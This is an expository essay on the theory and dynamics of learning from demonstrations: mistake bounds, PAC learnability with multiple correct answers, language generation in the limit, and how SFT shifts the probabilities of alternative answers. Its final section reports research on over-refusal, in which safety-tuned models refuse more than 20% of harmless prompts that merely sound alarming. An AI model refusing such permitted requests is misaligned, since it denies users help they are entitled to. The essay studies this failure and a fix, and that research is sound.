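In the first setting, a learner answers questions one at a time and sees a correct answer from the demonstrator after each attempt. It is never told whether its own answer was correct, and an answer that differs from the demonstrator's may still be correct.

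One approach is to discard every reward that rejects a demonstration, then give the answer that the most remaining rewards accept. This works well when each question has one right answer out of two, because every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rewards. When a question has several correct answers, most of the rewards that accept the learner's wrong answer may also accept the demonstrated one, so they remain.

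For example, suppose there are 500 questions and 1,001 rewards. The true reward accepts only answer 1 on every question. The other 1,000 rewards are divided into pairs, one pair per question. They accept both answers on every question except their own, where they accept only answer 0. On the first question, 1,000 rewards accept answer 0 and 999 accept answer 1, so the learner answers 0, which is wrong. The demonstration then eliminates only that question's pair. The same thing happens on all 500 questions.

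The improved method gives each reward a weight, initially 1, and does the following for each question:

1. For each possible answer, add up the weights of the rewards that accept it. Give the answer $\hat y$ with the largest total.
2. Look at the demonstrated answer $y$, and set the weight of every reward that rejects $y$ to zero.
3. Double the weight of every reward that accepts $y$ but rejects $\hat y$. Leave the weights of rewards that accept both as they are.

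On the same 500 questions, if ties go to answer 0, the totals develop like this:

| Question | Weight of the true reward | Total for answer 0 | Total for answer 1 | Learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1,000 | 999 | 0 (wrong) |
| Second | 2 | 998 | 998 | 0 (wrong) |
| Third | 4 | 996 | 998 | 1 (correct) |
| Fourth | 4 | 994 | 996 | 1 (correct) |

The total for answer 1 stays ahead by two from then on, so the learner makes two mistakes instead of 500.

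In general, the learner makes at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes. On any question, let $a$ be the total weight of the rewards that accept only the demonstrated answer, $b$ the total for those that accept only the learner's answer, and $c$ the total for those that accept both. The learner chose the answer with the largest total, so $b + c \ge a + c$, and therefore $b \ge a$. Doubling adds $a$ to the total weight, and elimination removes at least $b$, so the total never rises above its starting value of $|\mathcal{R}|$.

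The weight of the true reward never becomes zero, because it accepts every demonstration. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the true reward accepts $y$ and rejects $\hat y$, so its weight doubles. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed the total weight:

$$2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$$

With a million rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions there are and however many correct answers each one has.

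To use the method on a fixed dataset, the learner goes through the demonstrations once and keeps a copy of its policy at each step. It then answers each new question with a randomly chosen copy. The method's error is of order $\log|\mathcal{R}|/m$, the same form as the bound for likelihood fitting but with the reward class in place of the policy class. The questions must be independent draws from $\rho$, but the demonstrator may change style between questions or choose each answer in response to earlier ones. Syed and Schapire developed a similar method in 2007 for a wider class of problems. Joshi and colleagues believe the 2007 method's guarantee carries over to this setting at a slower rate, of order $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{R}|/m}$.

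The method also extends to pass@k, still with only one correct answer per question in the training data. The learner chooses its $k$ answers in turn, each time considering only the rewards that reject all the answers chosen so far. With a correspondingly larger increase in weights, the limit falls to $\log_{k+1}|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes. For a million rewards and nine answers, that is at most six mistakes.

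None of this teaches the learner which answers are correct. In the example with the strict and lenient rewards, it keeps answering 0 and never learns whether 1 would also have been acceptable. That is fine if the goal is one good answer, but producing all the valid answers is a harder problem.

### What a demonstrator can hide

The bound of $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ is useless if the reward class is infinite. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study which infinite classes are still learnable when each question has at most $\ell$ correct answers. Each hypothesis assigns a set of correct answers to every question, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 or 1. A class is learnable if, for any error $\varepsilon$ above zero and any required level of confidence, some finite number of examples is enough. The same number must work for every hypothesis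 in the class, every distribution of questions and every demonstrator who answers correctly.

The paper compares three kinds of feedback. With full sets, the learner sees every correct answer to each training question. With right-or-wrong feedback, which the paper calls bandit feedback, the learner proposes an answer and finds out only whether it is correct. With demonstrations, the learner sees one correct answer that someone else has chosen.

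A hypothesis class with three possible answers shows how much weaker demonstrations can be. Suppose answer 1 is a long general method for solving an examination question, and answers 2 and 3 are shortcuts. Under most of the hypotheses, the general method and exactly one shortcut earn full marks on each question, but which shortcut works varies from question to question without any pattern. Under one exceptional hypothesis, both shortcuts always earn full marks and the general method never does.

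A learner that sees the full set of correct answers needs only one example. If the set contains answer 1, the learner should always give answer 1, and otherwise it should always give answer 2. Learning from right-or-wrong feedback is just as quick, because the learner can try answer 1 once and see whether it is correct.

Now suppose the demonstrator never uses the general method and instead shows a working shortcut for each question. Under the exceptional hypothesis, a demonstrator could have happened to choose the same shortcuts, so a learner can't tell from them whether answer 1 is acceptable. The learner also can't tell which shortcut works on a new question.

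Hanneke and colleagues show that no learner can avoid this by giving the exceptional hypothesis a probability of 1/3 and choosing the working shortcut for each question by a coin flip. On a question outside the dataset, answer 1 is wrong with probability 1/3. Answer 2 is wrong only if the exceptional hypothesis is false and the other shortcut works, which has a probability of $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{3}$. The same is true of answer 3, so no choice of answer is better than guessing at random. For any number of demonstrations, there can be so many questions that nearly all new ones are outside the dataset.

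This failure is stronger than those in the two theorems about likelihood fitting, because it applies to every method of learning from these demonstrations. It doesn't contradict the mistake bound of Joshi and colleagues, because with $n$ questions the class contains $2^n + 1$ hypotheses, so the bound allows about $n$ mistakes, or one per question.

### The condition on intersections

Hanneke and colleagues also show that a class is learnable from demonstrations if and only if the class formed by intersecting up to $\ell+1$ of its hypotheses is learnable from full sets. The intersection of several hypotheses accepts only the answers that all of them accept.

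Intersections matter because a demonstrator can choose to show only answers that several hypotheses all accept, and the data then fit each of those hypotheses equally well. To succeed whichever hypothesis is true, a learner must give answers that nearly always satisfy all of them, so it must in effect learn their intersection. In the examination example, the working shortcut is the only answer that both an ordinary hypothesis and the exceptional one accept. The working shortcut varies without any pattern, so no finite number of examples is enough to predict it.

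Checking groups of at most $\ell+1$ hypotheses is enough because each hypothesis accepts at most $\ell$ answers to a question. Suppose a larger group has no correct answer in common on some question. Take one hypothesis from the group, and for each answer it accepts, pick another that rejects that answer. These hypotheses, at most $\ell+1$ in total, already have no answer in common.

Even when a class can be learned from demonstrations, learning it may take many more demonstrations than it would full sets of correct answers. Up to logarithmic factors, $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$ demonstrations are enough, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error and $\ell$ is the maximum number of correct answers per question, and some classes need that many. With up to three correct answers and a target error of 1%, $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$ is a million, while $1/\varepsilon$ is 100.

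The exponent arises because partial disagreements between hypotheses don't show up in demonstrations. Suppose that even the best answer to a question is wrong under a fraction $\nu$ of the hypotheses that still fit the data. If we draw $\ell+1$ of these hypotheses at random, the first accepts at most $\ell$ answers, and we can match each of these to a different one of the other hypotheses, which rejects it with probability at least $\nu$. So the group has no answer in common with probability at least $\nu^\ell$. If a group does have an answer in common, a demonstrator can show that answer without eliminating any hypothesis in the group. The learner may therefore have to rule out conflicts as rare as $\varepsilon^\ell$ to get the error down to $\varepsilon$.

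An example with two possible answers shows that this disadvantage can occur. Suppose 10,000 questions are arranged in a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns. For each question, a coin flip selects answer 1 or answer 2, and the selected answer is always correct. The unselected answer is also correct, unless it is answer 1 in one hidden row or answer 2 in one hidden column.

If the demonstrator always shows the selected answer, the demonstrations contain no information about the hidden row and column. On a question outside the dataset, either answer is wrong with probability $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{100}$, or 0.5%. The learner can do better only on questions it has seen, so halving the overall error takes about 6,900 demonstrations. A learner shown the full set of correct answers for each question needs about 200 examples on average before it sees a question for which only answer 2 is correct.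 That question reveals the hidden row, so the learner can then answer 2 in that row and 1 everywhere else, which fails on at most one question in the grid.

| Feedback | What the learner finds out | Examples needed in the examination case | How the number of examples can grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sets | Every correct answer | 1 | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Right or wrong | Whether its own proposal is correct | 1 | $1/\varepsilon$, times up to the number of possible answers |
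| Demonstrations | One correct answer of the demonstrator's choice | No number is enough | $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$, if the class is learnable at all |

The last column omits logarithmic factors and assumes a finite set of possible answers. The extra factor for right-or-wrong feedback appears because the learner in the proof guesses answers uniformly at random. This wouldn't work for text, where nearly every random string is wrong. RL on a language model avoids most of the extra factor because the model already produces sensible answers.

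These results are new and the full proofs are long. Hanneke and colleagues say they themselves proved the results on finite answer sets with full-set and right-or-wrong feedback, and developed the others with help from Claude and ChatGPT. The examination example and the argument that intersections are necessary are short enough to check by hand.

### From the theorems to language models

These guarantees are too loose to be useful at the scale of a real model. A reward model with a billion parameters of 32 bits each could represent up to $2^{32\text{ billion}}$ rewards, so the bound allows the hedging method 32 billion mistakes. Fine-tuning datasets are thousands of times smaller. The bound for likelihood fitting is also too loose if we count every policy a billion-parameter model could represent. Neither bound explains why SFT often works with a few thousand demonstrations.

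The hedging method is also impractical as it stands, because it stores a weight for each reward, so its running time and memory grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Joshi and colleagues hope that approximations that need less time and memory will work, but they don't settle which reward class to use or whether the method would beat likelihood fitting in practice. A developer would have to specify that class in advance, and the proof wouldn't hold if the true reward were missing from it.

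The limit of $\ell$ correct answers is also awkward for text, because counting differences in wording makes $\ell$ enormous and $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$ too large to be useful. Treating all solutions that use the same method as one answer would make $\ell$ small, but someone would have to decide which solutions use the same method.

The negative results are for worst cases, some of which pretraining makes unlikely. A language model would probably not learn to answer 0 to the 1,000 questions in its dataset and 1 to all the others. It uses the same parameters for every question, and a rule that always gives 0 is much easier to reach from a typical starting point than a list of 1,000 exceptions. The maximiser in Theorem 1 is a poor prediction of what SFT would do there. Pretraining could still lead a model to wrong answers when the true standard is unusual, for instance if a company forbids a programming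 style that is common everywhere else.

The examination example is harder to dismiss, because no learner can solve it from the demonstrations alone. But a pretrained model also has what it learned in pretraining. Suppose it has correctly learned that the general method earns full marks, and always uses it. Fine-tuning on demonstrations that use only shortcuts can then make the model less accurate, as with the geometry constructions earlier. On new questions, where the model can't tell which shortcut works, it minimizes expected loss by giving each shortcut a probability of one half and the general method zero. A model that did this would be right only half the time, even though a single check would show that the general method still earns full marks.

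## Can a learner that sees only correct examples produce the full range of valid answers?

In the finite-sample theorems, a learner has to give only one correct answer per question, which it can do without learning which other answers are correct. How much of the full set of correct answers a learner can produce is a separate problem, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) set up as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit*.

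An adversary picks an infinite set of strings from a list of candidate sets that the learner knows. The list may be infinite, as long as its candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The adversary then shows members of the chosen set one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but it must eventually show every member. After each example, the learner outputs a string. The learner wins if, from some step onwards, every output belongs to the chosen set and hasn't been shown yet. Nobody tells the learner whether its outputs are valid.

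Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm wins this game on every such list, as long as it can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate.

Suppose the candidates are the positive integers, the positive even numbers and the positive multiples of 4, and the adversary has shown 4, 8 and 12. All three candidates fit. The learner can safely output 16, 20, 24 and so on, because they are valid whichever candidate is true. But if the true set is the even numbers, the learner is leaving out valid numbers such as 6 and 10. With only three candidates, it will eventually be able to include them, because the adversary must at some point show a number like 6, which rules out the multiples of 4, but with an infinite list of candidates it may never produce the full range.

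### Generating from a set without identifying it

In 1967 Mark Gold studied a harder game, in which the learner must, from some point on, always name the right candidate. He showed that this is impossible in general, even for simple families such as the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists of candidates let the learner succeed.

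Suppose a list of candidate sets starts with the even numbers, followed by the multiples of 4, the multiples of 4 together with 2, the multiples of 4 together with 2 and 6, and so on. The adversary shows multiples of 4 until the learner names that set, which it must eventually do because that could be the true set. The adversary then shows 2 and more multiples of 4 until the learner names the candidate that includes 2. Then it shows 6, and so on. If the learner names each of these candidates in turn, the adversary ends up showing every even number. The true set is then the even numbers, but the learner has named a smaller set infinitely often.

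Generating from this list is easy. Every candidate contains the multiples of 4, so the learner can always output a new multiple of 4.

Other lists have no such common core. A learner that works through the candidates in order, generating from each one until an example contradicts it, fails if a candidate that is too large comes early. If the valid answers are the even numbers but the positive integers come first in the list, no example ever contradicts the positive integers, so the learner may go on producing odd numbers forever.

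Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by moving to smaller sets. At step $t$, their algorithm takes the first $t$ candidates and keeps those that contain every example so far. A kept candidate is "critical" if it is a subset of every kept candidate before it, and the algorithm generates from the last critical one. From some step onwards the true set is critical, because the examples have ruled out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain it. Since each critical candidate is a subset of the critical ones before it, the last is then either the true set or a subset of it, so the outputs are valid. However, that subset may contain only a very small part of the true set, and the algorithm never determines whether it could have used a larger one without generating invalid outputs.

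### When validity costs breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every valid learner has to lose breadth in this way. Two groups answered in 2024 that, for many lists, every valid learner must. They considered everything the learner could produce if the examples stopped at a given step, which I'll call its range.

The list based on multiples of 4 shows why. The adversary starts with multiples of 4, and a learner avoiding invalid outputs must eventually drop 2, 6, 10 and so on from its range. The adversary then shows 2, waits for the learner to restrict its range to 2 and the multiples of 4, and does the same with 6 and each number after it. If the learner never narrows its range at some stage, the adversary stays at that stage and the range includes invalid numbers forever. If the learner narrows its range at every stage, the true set is the even numbers, and each time it narrows,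 its range lacks infinitely many of them.

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, give this argument for a similar list of sets of integers. Their requirement, exhaustive generation, is fairly lenient because it allows finitely many invalid outputs after the examples stop and counts the examples and the learner's earlier outputs as covered. Neither allowance helps, because finitely many strings can't make up for infinitely many missing ones. They also show that on their list no randomised learner can meet the requirement with probability above one half at every late step.

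Which lists have this problem depends on how much a learner may miss. Exact breadth means the range eventually contains every unseen member of the true set and nothing else. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, prove that exact breadth is possible on exactly the lists that satisfy Angluin's condition for identification. Under that condition, every candidate has a finite "tell-tale" set of members, and no other candidate that contains the tell-tale lies strictly inside the first. The even numbers have no tell-tale on our list, because any finite sample of them also fits one of the smaller candidates.

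Approximate breadth lets the learner miss finitely many members of the true set. It requires only a weaker condition, under which a smaller candidate may contain a larger one's tell-tale if it lacks only finitely many of the larger one's members. Suppose the true set is either all the even numbers or all but one of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm withholds the smallest even number that hasn't appeared in the examples. If the true set is missing a number, the algorithm eventually withholds that number permanently. If it isn't, the withheld number keeps changing, and the algorithm's range always lacks one valid number.

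That changing range matters because a developer normally ends training with one fixed model. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the range must eventually stop changing, approximate breadth becomes as hard to achieve as exact breadth.

| Requirement | Lists that allow it | Even numbers, or all but one | Even numbers, or multiples of 4 plus a few others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs only | Every list | Possible | Possible |
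| Exact breadth | Angluin's condition | Impossible | Impossible |
| Approximate breadth | Weaker condition | Possible | Impossible |
| Exhaustive generation | Weaker condition | Possible | Impossible |
| Approximate breadth with a range that stops changing | Angluin's condition | Impossible | Impossible |

The regular languages fail even the weaker condition, and human languages are far more complicated than those.

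Drawing the examples at random, instead of letting an adversary choose them, doesn't solve the problem. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) draw the examples independently from a fixed distribution that covers the whole true set. They show that, for lists that don't allow identification, no learner in a large class can become both valid and broad with a probability that approaches one. This class includes every learner that writes one token at a time. If breadth isn't required, the probability of failure can fall exponentially with the number of examples. Their later paper removes the restriction to that class of learners.

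### How much of the set is within reach

Missing infinitely many strings could mean missing half of them or nearly all of them. Kleinberg and Wei introduced a way to tell these apart in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025). They put the members of the true set $K$ in a fixed order $k_1, k_2, \dots$ and let $O$ be the set of all strings that the learner outputs during the whole game. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) writes the lower density of $O$ in $K$ as

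$$\mu_{\text{low}}(O, K) = \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{|O \cap \{k_1, \dots, k_n\}|}{n}$$

This is the fraction of the first $n$ members that the learner ever produces, taken at its lowest recurring level as $n$ grows.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can have a density of zero. For example, the list could start with the set of even numbers, followed by the powers of 2, then the powers of 2 together with 6, then together with 6 and 10, then together with 6, 10 and 12, and so on. If the adversary shows the even numbers in increasing order, the algorithm only ever outputs powers of 2. It outputs nine of the first 1,000 even numbers, and the fraction keeps falling as more even numbers are counted.

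Better algorithms avoid this. Kleinberg and Wei's first algorithm guarantees a lower density of at least 1/8 on every list, according to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026). Their follow-up, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), mainly asks how large this guarantee can be. The answer is 1/2, which *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes as achievable on every list and impossible to improve.

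No learner can guarantee a density above 1/2, even if it knows the true set from the start. At nearly every step, the adversary can show the earliest member that neither side has produced, leaving the strings the learner has already produced for rare steps. Each side produces at most one new string per step, so the learner produces at most about half of the members first. Because the adversary eventually shows every member, a density of 1/2 means that the learner produces half of them before seeing them, which I think makes the constant more impressive than it sounds.

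The density guarantee is also consistent with the impossibility results, because it counts outputs over an endless game in which examples keep arriving. On the list with multiples of 4, a learner that sees 10 can conclude that 6 is valid. If the examples stop there, there may still be infinitely many even numbers it can't produce.

Density depends on the chosen order, which determines which strings count as early or important. Because density is averaged from the start of that order, it can hide local gaps. If a learner produces half of the first million strings and then almost none of the next thousand, the average barely changes. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* shows that on some lists every valid learner must leave arbitrarily large stretches of the true set thinly covered. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) adds a trade-off between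 candidates on a particular list. If a valid learner guarantees a density of $x$ on one special candidate and $y$ on all the others, then $x + y \le 1/2$. For example, a learner that guarantees 0.3 on the special candidate can guarantee at most 0.2 on each of the others.

### What examples of invalid answers would change

In theory, labelled examples of invalid strings remove the obstacle. Building on Gold's work, Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner given both valid and invalid examples can achieve exact breadth on every list. Going through the candidates in order failed with valid examples alone because they never contradict a candidate that is too large, but an invalid example rules out every candidate that contains it. If the true set is the multiples of 4 together with the number 2, a label marking 6 as invalid eliminates the even numbers and every other candidate that contains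 6.

Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that human feedback after pretraining could help in the same way, by reducing invalid outputs with less loss of variety. This is a reasonable reading of their theorem, but it assumes much better feedback than developers have. The invalid examples must eventually cover everything outside the true set, and every label must be correct. A checker that could rate any string would be enough, since the learner could propose every string in turn. Raters who compare a few of the model's own answers cover far fewer strings, and if a rater rejects a valid answer, the method above discards the true set.

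Charikar and Pabbaraju let the learner ask, at each step, whether one string of its choice is valid. Their theorem on this feedback covers how soon the outputs become valid, but not their breadth. For some lists of candidates, asking lets the learner produce only valid outputs after a fixed number of examples, whichever candidate is correct and whatever order the examples come in. No fixed number would be enough for these lists if the learner couldn't ask.

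### How far the comparison with fine-tuning holds

To apply the game to SFT, we can treat a prompt and an acceptable answer to it as one string. The true set then contains all such strings, and the demonstrations are some of them.

Unlike SFT, the game eventually shows the learner every member. A dataset with one answer per prompt leaves out most acceptable pairs, however many prompts it has. When some members may never appear, breadth can fail with just two candidates. If the adversary never shows 6, 10 or any other even number outside the multiples of 4, the learner sees the same examples whether the target is the even numbers or the multiples of 4. The demonstrator who never writes a loop creates the same problem. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) studies games in which the adversary may leave members out, including an extreme version in which it shows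 nothing at all.

Prompts are a smaller difficulty. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their main result to a game with prompts, as long as every candidate contains arbitrarily long completions of each prompt. But there may be no fixed number of examples that is enough, even with only two candidates. Suppose all strings that start with "a" are valid, while strings that start with "b" must have odd length under one candidate and even length under the other. A learner that has seen only examples starting with "a", however many, still has to guess which lengths are valid when the prompt is "b".

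A more serious problem is that exact and approximate breadth ignore probabilities. They count a string as covered if the learner could ever produce it, so a model that writes the loop a tenth of the time is no broader than one that writes it once in a billion samples. An ordinary language model gives every string some probability, so unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, its range includes every valid answer and every invalid one. Kalavasis and colleagues' first paper left open the more relevant question of how much of the probability of valid strings a model must miss if it may give invalid outputs at some fixed rate.

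A developer also can't use these guarantees to work out whether a particular dataset, say 100,000 demonstrations, is large enough. The learner becomes valid after some finite number of examples, but that number can depend on the true set and the order of the examples, and the learner generally can't detect when it has reached that number.

I think these theorems differ most from SFT in requiring the learner to succeed on every candidate, however contrived. On the list with multiples of 4, the learner has to allow for a set that includes 2, 6 and 10 but not 14. A person who had seen 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 would guess the even numbers and would usually be right. A pretrained model can make similar guesses. It may treat the loop as acceptable after seeing only slices. These theorems don't rule that out, but such a guess fails when the true standard is unusual.

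## Does training on one answer make other valid answers more or less likely?

A model trained only on slices may still come to accept the loop, because in a real network all the logits depend on the same parameters. The update that makes the slice more likely also moves the loop's logit, possibly upwards, which can offset some or all of the penalty. This can't happen when every answer has its own independent logit.

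### Three factors in one training step

Ren and Sutherland give a formula for this side effect. Suppose a gradient step of size $\eta$ trains the model on answer $y_u$ to prompt $x_u$, and we want to know what happens to the answers to prompt $x_o$, which may be the same prompt. If each answer is a single choice, the change in their log-probabilities is

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x_o)\; \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\; \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

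where the approximation leaves out terms of order $\eta^2$. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

The error signal, $\mathcal{G}$, is the prediction minus the one-hot target, as in the independent case.

The similarity term, $\mathcal{K}$, is the empirical neural tangent kernel. Each entry is the dot product of two parameter gradients, one for a logit on $x_o$ and one for a logit on $x_u$. The entry is large and positive if the same parameter changes raise both logits, and zero if the logits depend on different parameters. When there is a single prompt and each logit is its own parameter, $\mathcal{K}$ is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the independent case.

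The term for the current prediction, $\mathcal{A} = I - \mathbf{1}\pi^\top$, turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities. An answer therefore becomes more likely only if its logit change is greater than this average.

We can add similarity to the earlier example, in which A, B and C are valid, W is wrong, and A is the demonstration. Suppose that A's logit has a kernel entry of 0.8 with either B's or W's, all other pairs are independent, and each logit has an entry of 1 with itself. One step of size 1 then gives these probabilities:

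| Answer | Before | All independent | A similar to B | A similar to W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (valid, demonstrated) | 0.400 | 0.605 | 0.483 | 0.558 |
| B (valid) | 0.300 | 0.184 | 0.303 | 0.184 |
| C (valid) | 0.200 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
| W (wrong) | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.121 |

When a valid alternative B is similar to the trained answer A, the lift almost exactly cancels the penalty, but the same lift also makes a wrong answer W more likely if W is similar to A. Spillover therefore helps valid alternatives only if the model happens to represent them as more similar to A than wrong answers are.

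The rise in B's probability is also temporary. In the column where A is similar to B, the first step raises B's logit by 0.18, slightly more than the average rise of 0.15. The second step raises it by 0.11, but the average rise is now 0.14, because A's logit rises faster and A now has a larger share of the probability. B's probability drops to 0.290 and keeps falling with further steps.

### Which answers rose and which fell

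To test this on language models, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 5,000 examples from each of two datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, which pair each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The preferred answer served as the demonstration. For 500 of the training prompts, they collected other answers and measured each one's log-probability after every 25 updates.

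One of the prompts asks how to remove cigarette odour from a room. The preferred answer asks the user what happened, and the rejected answer offers more help if the user describes the situation. The researchers had ChatGPT rephrase both answers. They also paired the prompt with text that doesn't answer it, such as a question about upcoming video games and a sentence about a purple cat dancing under the stars. The averages over all 500 prompts followed these patterns:

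| Text paired with the prompt | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| The demonstrated answer | Rises throughout |
| ChatGPT's rephrasings of it | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The rejected answer to the same prompt | Rises slightly, then falls |
| A preferred answer to a prompt outside the training set | Rises slightly, then falls |
| A random English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| A preferred answer to another training prompt | Rises throughout, but more slowly than the demonstration |
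| The demonstrated answer with its words shuffled | Falls throughout |

Early in training, a demonstration made other reasonable answers more likely, but it also made the purple cat more likely. Much of this early increase probably comes from the model adapting to ordinary English in the style of the dataset. Shuffled words, which don't resemble that style, did not become more likely.

Ren and Sutherland attribute the later fall to the shrinking error signal. In their account, as the model becomes more confident in the demonstration, the indirect lift weakens and the downward pressure from probabilities having to sum to one outweighs it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same error signal drives both effects in their formula, so a smaller signal weakens both. In the worked example, B's probability starts to fall because the average rise in the logits overtakes the rise in B's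 logit.

Comparing rephrasings with the answers each model wrote before fine-tuning gives better evidence that meaning matters too. During fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, these original answers lost probability faster than ChatGPT's rephrasings of the demonstration did. Rephrasings of the rejected answer did not fall more slowly than the original answers. When the researchers instead trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the rejected answers, rephrasings of the preferred answer fell as fast as the original answers, and rephrasings of the rejected answer fell slightly more slowly. Training on a demonstration therefore lowers the probability of its rewordings, but by less than it lowers the probability of the model's original answers, which the researchers count among the reasonable responses.

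Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, covers the same experiments and reports that the likelihood of random sentences usually started to fall earlier than that of preferred answers to prompts outside the training set. The formula predicts this if the preferred answers, which are also helpful replies, are more similar to the demonstrations and so get a stronger lift. Ren also notes that the experiments cover only small models and medium-sized datasets.

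### What counts as similar

The kernel measures how similarly the model's parameters produce two texts, which need not match a person's judgement of their similarity. Ren and Sutherland found that their models treated all of ChatGPT's responses as very similar, even when their meanings differed greatly. Training on one ChatGPT text affected the probability of other ChatGPT texts more than that of the human-preference answer it rephrased. They suggest that the phrases a language model uses most often act as a kind of fingerprint. If so, a demonstration can make another answer more likely because the same model wrote both.

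They also had ChatGPT write versions that kept the form of an answer but changed its meaning. These usually had a higher probability than versions that kept the meaning but changed the wording, which the researchers took as a sign that SFT might be more sensitive to format than to content. But when they compared training prompts with test prompts, having the prompt in the training data appeared to raise the probability of the meaning-preserving versions more.

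It matters whether a valid alternative rewords the demonstration, uses a different method or gives a different opinion. "Could you tell me more about the smell?" rewords a request for details. The loop is a different method from the slice, and a case against closing a town centre to cars is a different opinion from a case for it. The experiments test rewordings directly, but no group of answers isolates different methods or opinions. The closest group is the rejected answers to the same prompts, which are often reasonable and may take another approach, though some are simply worse. We therefore can't infer from the lift measured for rewordings whether the loop becomes more or less likely.

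Even a rise in a different answer's log-probability would be hard to interpret, because the log-probability adds up changes over all of its tokens. Suppose an answer uses a different method and continues for 50 tokens after the first token that differs from the demonstration. Training raises the log-probability of each of these 50 tokens by 0.1, because the model gets used to the style, but cuts the probability of the first differing token from 0.3 to 0.03. The total log-probability rises by $5 - 2.3 = 2.7$, so this exact text becomes about 15 times as likely, even though the model now chooses its method a tenth as often.

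The size of the numbers also calls for caution. In one comparison, the average log-probability of the demonstrated answers rose from about −130 to −90 during SFT. A log-probability of −90 is a probability below $10^{-39}$, so for a typical prompt the model still almost never writes the demonstrated answer word for word. To find out which methods or opinions survive, researchers would have to sample answers and sort them, or add up the probabilities of many texts that share a method.

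### Spillover to wrong answers

In the table's least welcome result, training on questions A and B, each with its preferred answer, kept raising the probability of B's answer as a reply to A. This happens because B's answer resembles A's and because the model trains on B's answer directly whenever B comes up. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases that belong to another.

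Ren illustrates the idea with a model that imports `fscore` from the Python library scikit-learn. No such function exists, but people use the name informally in forum posts about the F1 score. The example concerns pretraining data, so it is an analogy for SFT, and Ren presents the explanation as a hypothesis. The experiments show that the probability of mismatched answers rises, but they don't measure how often the models give them. If the hypothesis is right, the effect should be strongest between similar questions, where a wrong answer is also hardest to notice.

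Fine-tuning only on correct answers may barely reduce the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 6,615 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark, each paired only with its correct answer. One question asks which substance is a compound. The correct answer is table salt, and one of the wrong options is salt water. On questions outside the training set, accuracy rose from 60% to 66%. Correct answers became more likely, but the likelihood of the wrong options fell only slightly, so the model still didn't separate the two sharply.

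They then trained a second copy of the model on wrong answers and scored each option by its log-likelihood under the first copy minus its log-likelihood under the second. This raised accuracy to 81%. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Even on new questions, the second copy's fine-tuning made wrong answers more likely and correct ones less likely, although it included no correct answers. This spillover to other plausible wrong answers is useful here because subtracting the second copy's log-likelihood lowers their scores.

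Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the base model already had the knowledge it needed and that the wrong answers made that knowledge usable. A few hundred wrong answers could hardly have taught it much science. But the second copy also helped when it was trained on answers from an unrelated benchmark, such as "is playing the piano". Accuracy then reached about 70%, so part of the gain doesn't depend on learning which science answers are wrong. The method only chooses between given options and can't easily write its own answers.

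### Refusals that spread to harmless prompts

Spillover can also carry the same answer from one prompt to another. Developers rely on this when they train a model to refuse harmful requests, since they can't list every such request in advance. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful test prompts. But all three also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that merely looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process".

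Lu and colleagues also tracked the total probability that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model assigned to a fixed list of refusals during training. On a request to describe how a hurricane forms, that probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. Training shifted probability from good answers to refusals on this harmless prompt even though the dataset contained 20 times as many ordinary answers as refusals.

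They trace this to the similarity term, which they estimate was especially large between harmful prompts and harmless ones that looked harmful. To test the explanation, they added a training stage before SFT that pushed the model's internal representations of these two kinds of prompt apart. The measured similarity fell, and so did the number of refusals. On OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts with alarming wording, the share that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered rose from 34% to 71%. Its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts barely changed, from 95% to 94%.

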